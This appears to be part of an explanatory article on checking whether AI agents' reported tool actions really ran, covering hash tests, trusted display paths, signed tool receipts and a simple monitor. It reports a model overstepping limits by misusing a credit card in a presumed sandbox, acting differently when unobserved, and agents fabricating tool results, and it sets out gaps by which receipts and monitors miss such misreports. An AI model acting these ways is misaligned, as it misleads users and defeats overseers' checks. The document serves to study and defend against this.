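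Training may encourage models to suspect a simulation, since much of it takes place in simulated environments, where the suspicion is correct. In one training task, Mythos 5 noted that paying with a colleague's credit card could be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts with similar excuses in about 0.025 percent of the model's training episodes. The habit did no harm in training, but it is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a sandbox from a real system.

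A model that suspects a test could also behave better than usual, if it expects somebody to grade its conduct. A small result from the Mythos 5 recording points in this direction. In 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, the model admitted that it might be causing real harm. The figure rose to 27 percent when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the model's operators would not read. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is in normal use, and a researcher who sees only the test can't tell which.

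## How to check and mark what really ran

Anthropic's models had to judge whether a network was real from the text they received. A person who doubts an AI system's output can usually look outside the conversation, and the best checks require this.

### Checks a user can make

If an agent reports that it has saved a log file on the user's laptop, the user can open the file's folder and compare the agent's report with a detail the model could not have guessed, such as the file's exact size or last line. If the detail matches, the agent almost certainly had access to the real file. A matching file name is much weaker evidence, because the model could have seen the name earlier in the conversation or picked a common one.

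A mismatch is harder to interpret because the file may have changed since the agent read it, or the agent may have been working in a sandbox rather than on the laptop. A match confirms only the detail the user checked. An agent can get a file's size right and still invent an error on line 12.

Software can make some of these comparisons automatically. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) recommends this for agents that carry out long web tasks whose steps the operator can't observe. A checking program opens every page the agent cites, reruns its calculations and compares important figures with an independent source. In one of Basu's examples, the agent gives a share price of $150 and a financial data service gives $148.50. Opening the cited pages is an imperfect test because a real page may have changed or the website may block automatic visits.

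The user can also have the agent read the file again in a fresh call, preferably in a new conversation on the same machine. An invented file exists only in the old conversation, so the model has nothing to copy from in a new one. The user should ask for the file's last line without hinting at what it says. A real file may also be missing if the new conversation gets a new sandbox. The agent could invent the second reading too, so it helps to check the log for the tool call.

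An agent's claim that it ran something is very weak evidence that it did. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models to consider whether they needed a tool before using one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, then tended to describe its plan to call a tool without ever writing a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent. Even the `OK` or `FAILED` line that reduced false reports in Gemini 2.5 Flash is written by the model, so it can also be false.

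Finally, the user can look for contradictions in state, like the network addresses that disagreed in the simulated session, though finding none proves little.

### The hash of a random string

A more decisive test is to ask for a result that is nearly impossible to produce without running a program. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing one character of the text changes the whole code. An MD5 hash has 32 characters and a SHA-256 hash has 64, according to a list in *StringLLM* (2024). Here is MD5 on a Linux machine:

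```
$ printf 'hello' | md5sum
5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592  -
$ printf 'hello\n' | md5sum
b1946ac92492d2347c6235b4d2611184  -
```

The second text differs from the first only by an invisible line break at the end.

These two hashes would be useless as a test because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a model may have memorized the hash of a common word like "hello". A better test uses a long random string, which the user can generate with a password manager, for example, and hash with SHA-256 on their own computer. They then give the assistant the string, but not the hash, and ask it to run a program that computes the hash. There are 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, possible answers, so a correct guess is practically impossible.

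It is still unclear whether a model could work out a hash step by step without running a hashing program. Pai and Xian (2026) tried something close to this in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They split MD5 into 196 small tool calls. Ordinary programs did the arithmetic, but the model had to choose each call and carry four large numbers from one step to the next.

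On one service, 34 runs produced a hash, which was correct in 21 of them, and another 71 runs never produced one. In a second version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact arithmetic programs with another copy of the model, which computed each step three times and took the majority answer. They report that the two models could compute the hash this way.

A correct hash is not absolute proof that a hashing program ran, at least for a short string. The tested inputs had at most 55 characters, which MD5 processes as a single block. A string of 600 characters takes ten blocks. If a model had an independent 62 percent chance of getting each block right (21 out of 34), its chance of getting all ten right would be `0.62¹⁰`, or less than 1 percent. This estimate is generous because it leaves out the unfinished runs and assumes exact arithmetic. Speed is another clue. At the fastest reported rate, about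 2.5 seconds per step, a model would take about eight minutes to complete 196 steps, while a program hashes a short string almost instantly.

The model may miscopy a long string into the tool call, and a single wrong character or stray line break gives a completely different hash. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that nothing ran. The user can avoid the copying by uploading the string in a file and asking for the file's hash.

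A correct hash shows that code ran somewhere, but it doesn't show which machine ran it or what access the code had, because the same text has the same hash on a laptop, in a sandbox and on OpenAI's own servers. Even if ChatGPT had passed this test in January 2025, the result wouldn't have shown whether the command to delete every file could reach anything important.

To test whether the agent can read files on a particular machine, the user can put a new random string in a file there and ask for the file's hash without showing the agent the string. As with a random code planted in a system prompt, the agent is very unlikely to guess the right answer. To test whether the agent can write to the machine, the user can ask it to save a given string to a file there and then open the file themselves.

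The hash is also evidence for only one call. An agent that computes it correctly at the start of a session can still invent the result of the next command, so a user who cares about a particular result should test that result.

### Two kinds of text in one window

Users need these tests partly because chat programs often show the application's own messages and the model's words in the same window. A customer of a hosted model "receives text and nothing else", according to *Sable* (2026), and the model can write "File saved" or draw a progress bar as easily as the application can.

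Fake login screens posed this problem in computer security decades ago. Someone would leave a program running on a shared computer to display the usual request for a name and password. When the next user typed them in, the program stored them and displayed an error, and then the real login screen appeared. Most victims probably assumed they had mistyped the password.

The remedy was the "trusted path", a channel between a person and the operating system that ordinary programs cannot imitate or intercept. On Windows, Ctrl+Alt+Delete provides one. The operating system handles this key combination itself, so a fake login window cannot respond to it.

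Web browsers use screen space in a similar way. A web page can draw almost anything inside its own area, including a padlock, but it can't normally draw on the address bar above. Attackers get around this by drawing a fake browser window, with its own address bar, inside the page. The fake window can't move past the edge of the page, but few people would think to check by dragging it.

The equivalent for a chatbot would be an area that only the harness can write to. Chat and coding products commonly do part of this by showing a tool call in a separate panel that opens to reveal the command and its output. The developer interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic already supply the information for such a panel. But if the model can put a similar-looking box in its reply, users can mistake that box for the real panel, just as they can mistake a padlock drawn on a web page for the browser's own. Separating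 the harness's output from the model's is even harder in coding agents that run in a terminal, because everything there is text.

A panel also helps only if users notice when it is missing. The o3 model's claims about its laptop would have appeared without one, and a user who had never thought about panels would have had no reason to be suspicious. An application could help by labeling any terminal-style text that did not come from a tool as "written by the model".

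### How a receipt works

A panel can show that a tool ran, but the model can still misreport the result in the paragraph below. Receipts let software compare the two. Basu's system, NabaOS, works like this when a user asks for messages from Alice:

1. The model requests an email search.
2. The harness runs the search and makes a receipt, which it signs with a secret key that the model never sees.
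3. The harness gives the model the search results and the receipt's ID.
4. The model writes its answer and adds a list of its factual claims. It labels each one as, for example, a direct result or an inference, and names the receipt that supports it.
5. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts.
6. The user sees the answer with a label, from "Fully Verified" down to "Unreliable", or "Ungrounded" for claims with no evidence from a tool.

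The receipt in this example contains the following (slightly simplified):

```
id:            a unique number
tool_name:     email_search
input_hash:    SHA-256 of the search request
output_hash:   SHA-256 of the raw results
result_count:  3
facts:         sender Alice, subject "Deadline update"
timestamp:     when the search ran
signature:     HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash |
                           output_hash | timestamp, SECRET_KEY)
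```

HMAC is a standard way of hashing a text with a secret key, so that only somebody with the key can produce the right signature. If the model makes up a search, there is no valid receipt to cite. If its output lists five messages from Alice but the checking program finds a count of 3, the program flags the error.

The model's labels matter most for inferences. "Alice sent three emails" can come straight from the search, but "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference from the emails, even if a reasonable one. Basu took the categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which distinguishes perception from inference and testimony. About 92 percent of Claude's answers included the labels, compared with 85 percent for open-weight models. The system treats an answer without labels as ungrounded.

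The published design has a small gap. Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula doesn't include the count or the extracted facts. Someone who could edit the stored receipt could change the count from 3 to 5, and the signature would still be valid. The checking program could close the gap by recounting the raw results, since the signature covers their hash.

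### What the NabaOS detection rates measure

Basu tested the system on 1,800 examples in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each had a request, simulated tool results and an answer. Of these, 600 answers were correct, and 1,200 contained an error that Basu had inserted, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". There were 200 examples of each kind of error:

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
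| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4 percent of the correct answers and took about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative, a small classifier trained on features of the text, caught 68 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct answers.

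The results are promising, but some of the numbers are inconsistent. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the six rates above average 87 percent. The two figures should agree because each kind of error had the same number of examples. Also, a single run on 200 examples would give a rate that is a multiple of 0.5 percent, and none of the six rates is a multiple of 0.5. Basu may have averaged several runs, which could explain the six rates but not the difference between 87 and 91 percent.

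The system missed about 6 percent of the invented tool calls, which is also surprising. Basu inserted these as references to calls that didn't exist, so looking up their IDs should catch every one.

Real errors may be subtler than inserted ones, as Basu acknowledges, and they are probably much rarer than in the test, where two thirds of the answers contained an error. If only 200 out of 10,000 answers contained one, then at the published rates the system would flag 182 of the 200 bad answers and 392 of the 9,800 good ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

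The released NabaOS software may lack the main feature that Basu's paper describes, which is checking an agent's prose against its tool receipts. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, cites the project's code and states that it does not do this check. Maxwell has built a competing system, however, and may have missed the feature.

### Tying a claim to its source

A genuine citation and an accurate log can each pass their own check even if they don't belong to the answer they accompany. Somebody might attach a real citation to the wrong sentence, or pair an answer with the log of another run.

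In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) create each receipt by hashing four things together: the position of the claim in the answer, the exact passage that supports it, the version of the document, and the ordered list of everything the agent did up to that point. If someone replaces any of these, the combined hash no longer matches.

This caught 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. When the researchers moved a claim from one answer to another, the joint receipt exposed 99 percent of the cases, compared with 18 percent for separate citations and logs.

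However, the receipt doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues use a separate check for that, and its simplest version accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. Suppose a passage reads "The backup did not finish before the restart" and the agent claims "The backup did finish before the restart". Every word of the claim is in the passage, so the check accepts it. When they tested this weakness, the check accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it.

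A better check, which also looks for conflicting numbers, names and statements, wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of unsupported claims in a larger test, compared with 32.3 percent for the word-overlap check. The better check also rejected some claims that the passage supported.

This design shows more precisely than NabaOS which sentence depends on which evidence, but it relies more heavily on whoever keeps the log. Its hashes need no secret key, so anyone who could rewrite the whole record could also recompute them. Hu and colleagues state that they assume an honest recorder.

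### Signing outside the agent

Maxwell's system separates the recorder further from the agent. A program between the agent and its tools relays their messages and signs a receipt for each call. It uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so a customer could verify a receipt without being able to forge one. NabaOS uses the same secret key for both, so anyone who can check a signature can also make one.

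The program also records whether each call succeeded, returned an error, was rejected by the tool before running, or ended when the tool crashed partway through. Only a successful call can support a claim that the agent did something. A small language classifier finds such claims in the agent's reply, and ordinary code compares them with the receipts. For example, if the agent writes that it deleted `draft.txt`, the receipts must include a successful deletion of that file.

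Maxwell tested this on 250 stored cases and on 60 replies from agents using live tools, and compared it with two larger language models acting as judges:

| System | Accuracy, stored cases | Accuracy, live tools | Honest replies flagged, live tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Guard | 93.2% | 76.7% | 38.2% |
| Epistemic Guard without receipts | 84.8% | 58.3% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B as judge | 86.8% | 80.0% | 35.3% |
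| Phi-4-14B as judge | 86.4% | 65.0% | 61.8% |

The live results are more relevant to everyday use. The model had no tools in 100 of the stored cases, so there were no receipts to compare, and the system scored the same on those cases with or without that step. With live tools, it caught 25 of the 26 false replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest ones. Mistral-NeMo did slightly better overall, though the difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of 60. The comparison with the version that ignored receipts is clearer and shows that the receipts helped.

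The 13 false alarms are a serious problem. Six involved tools whose names the system didn't recognize. The other seven were reports that the agent had tried something and failed, which is the kind of honesty a developer would want to encourage. Maxwell accepts the trade-off because a false alarm leads to only one retry, whereas a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. But a model made to redo an honest failure report may replace it with a less honest one that passes.

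The separate program can only sign what passes through it. If the agent can also run commands directly, those actions leave no receipt.

### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt can be valid even when the agent looked up the wrong thing. If a user asks about the weather in London and the agent looks up Manchester, the receipt will accurately record a search for Manchester. When Gurram made substitutions of this kind and the altered call ran without an error, 71.0 percent of the answers were wrong, compared with 26.3 percent when the same models did the same tasks normally. To catch this, a checking program would have to compare the search with the user's request as well as with the answer.

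The tool itself may also be simulated. A receipt records what came back to the harness, and if a language model wrote that result, as in Anthropic's Petri tests, the signature would be just as valid. In the NabaOS benchmark, for example, the receipts describe the results of simulated tools. Maxwell similarly notes that a faulty or malicious tool can report success when it has done nothing, and the false report still gets a genuine signature.

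Cryptographic proofs of a model's own computation also can't show whether the commands in its output really ran. *Sable* describes a way for a company to prove that a particular model produced a given answer, which would help a customer who suspects the company of substituting a cheaper model. For Degrave's terminal, such a proof would confirm only that ChatGPT had written the text, which was never in doubt. Basu makes the same objection to these proofs in general and adds that they can take minutes per answer.

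Outside a laboratory, it also matters who holds the signing key. If a company runs the model, the tools and the signing program, its receipts can protect customers from the model's mistakes, but they can't settle a dispute with the company.

### A monitor that mostly withheld answers

A simpler approach is to withhold an answer whenever the log looks suspicious. Gurram tried this with a monitor that used no language model and took a few millionths of a second per run. The monitor withheld the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that wasn't in any tool result.

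At first the monitor seemed to work. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 percent. But the monitor had withheld a third of all the answers, and withholding answers at random would also have reduced the number of wrong ones. At the same rate, it would have left:

`55.8% × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 37.1%`

Only about 4 of the 23 percentage points therefore came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

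Those figures relied on the simple word-matching score. When Gurram rescored 475 of the tasks with his stricter check, even that small advantage disappeared. The monitor had withheld 186 answers. Without it, the agent had got 100 of these tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 or so expected in a random selection of 186. The agent gave 144 correct answers without the monitor and only 41 with it. Some of this is chance, because the comparison used separate runs and GPT-4o-mini's results vary from run to run, but the results don't support the idea that the monitor can pick out wrong answers.

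The rule about numbers was particularly poor. It sometimes flagged list numbering, or part of a date, as an unsupported figure. The monitor also could not detect results invented without any tool call, because there was no tool output to compare them with. The filter in the metal-printing assistant was better suited to that case.

The rule about tool errors did better under the simple scoring, but mainly because the harness caused so many errors by not specifying which arguments each tool required. Once Gurram added that information, the rule rarely had errors to catch, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy under the stricter scoring rose from 28.2 to 54.5 percent without any monitor.
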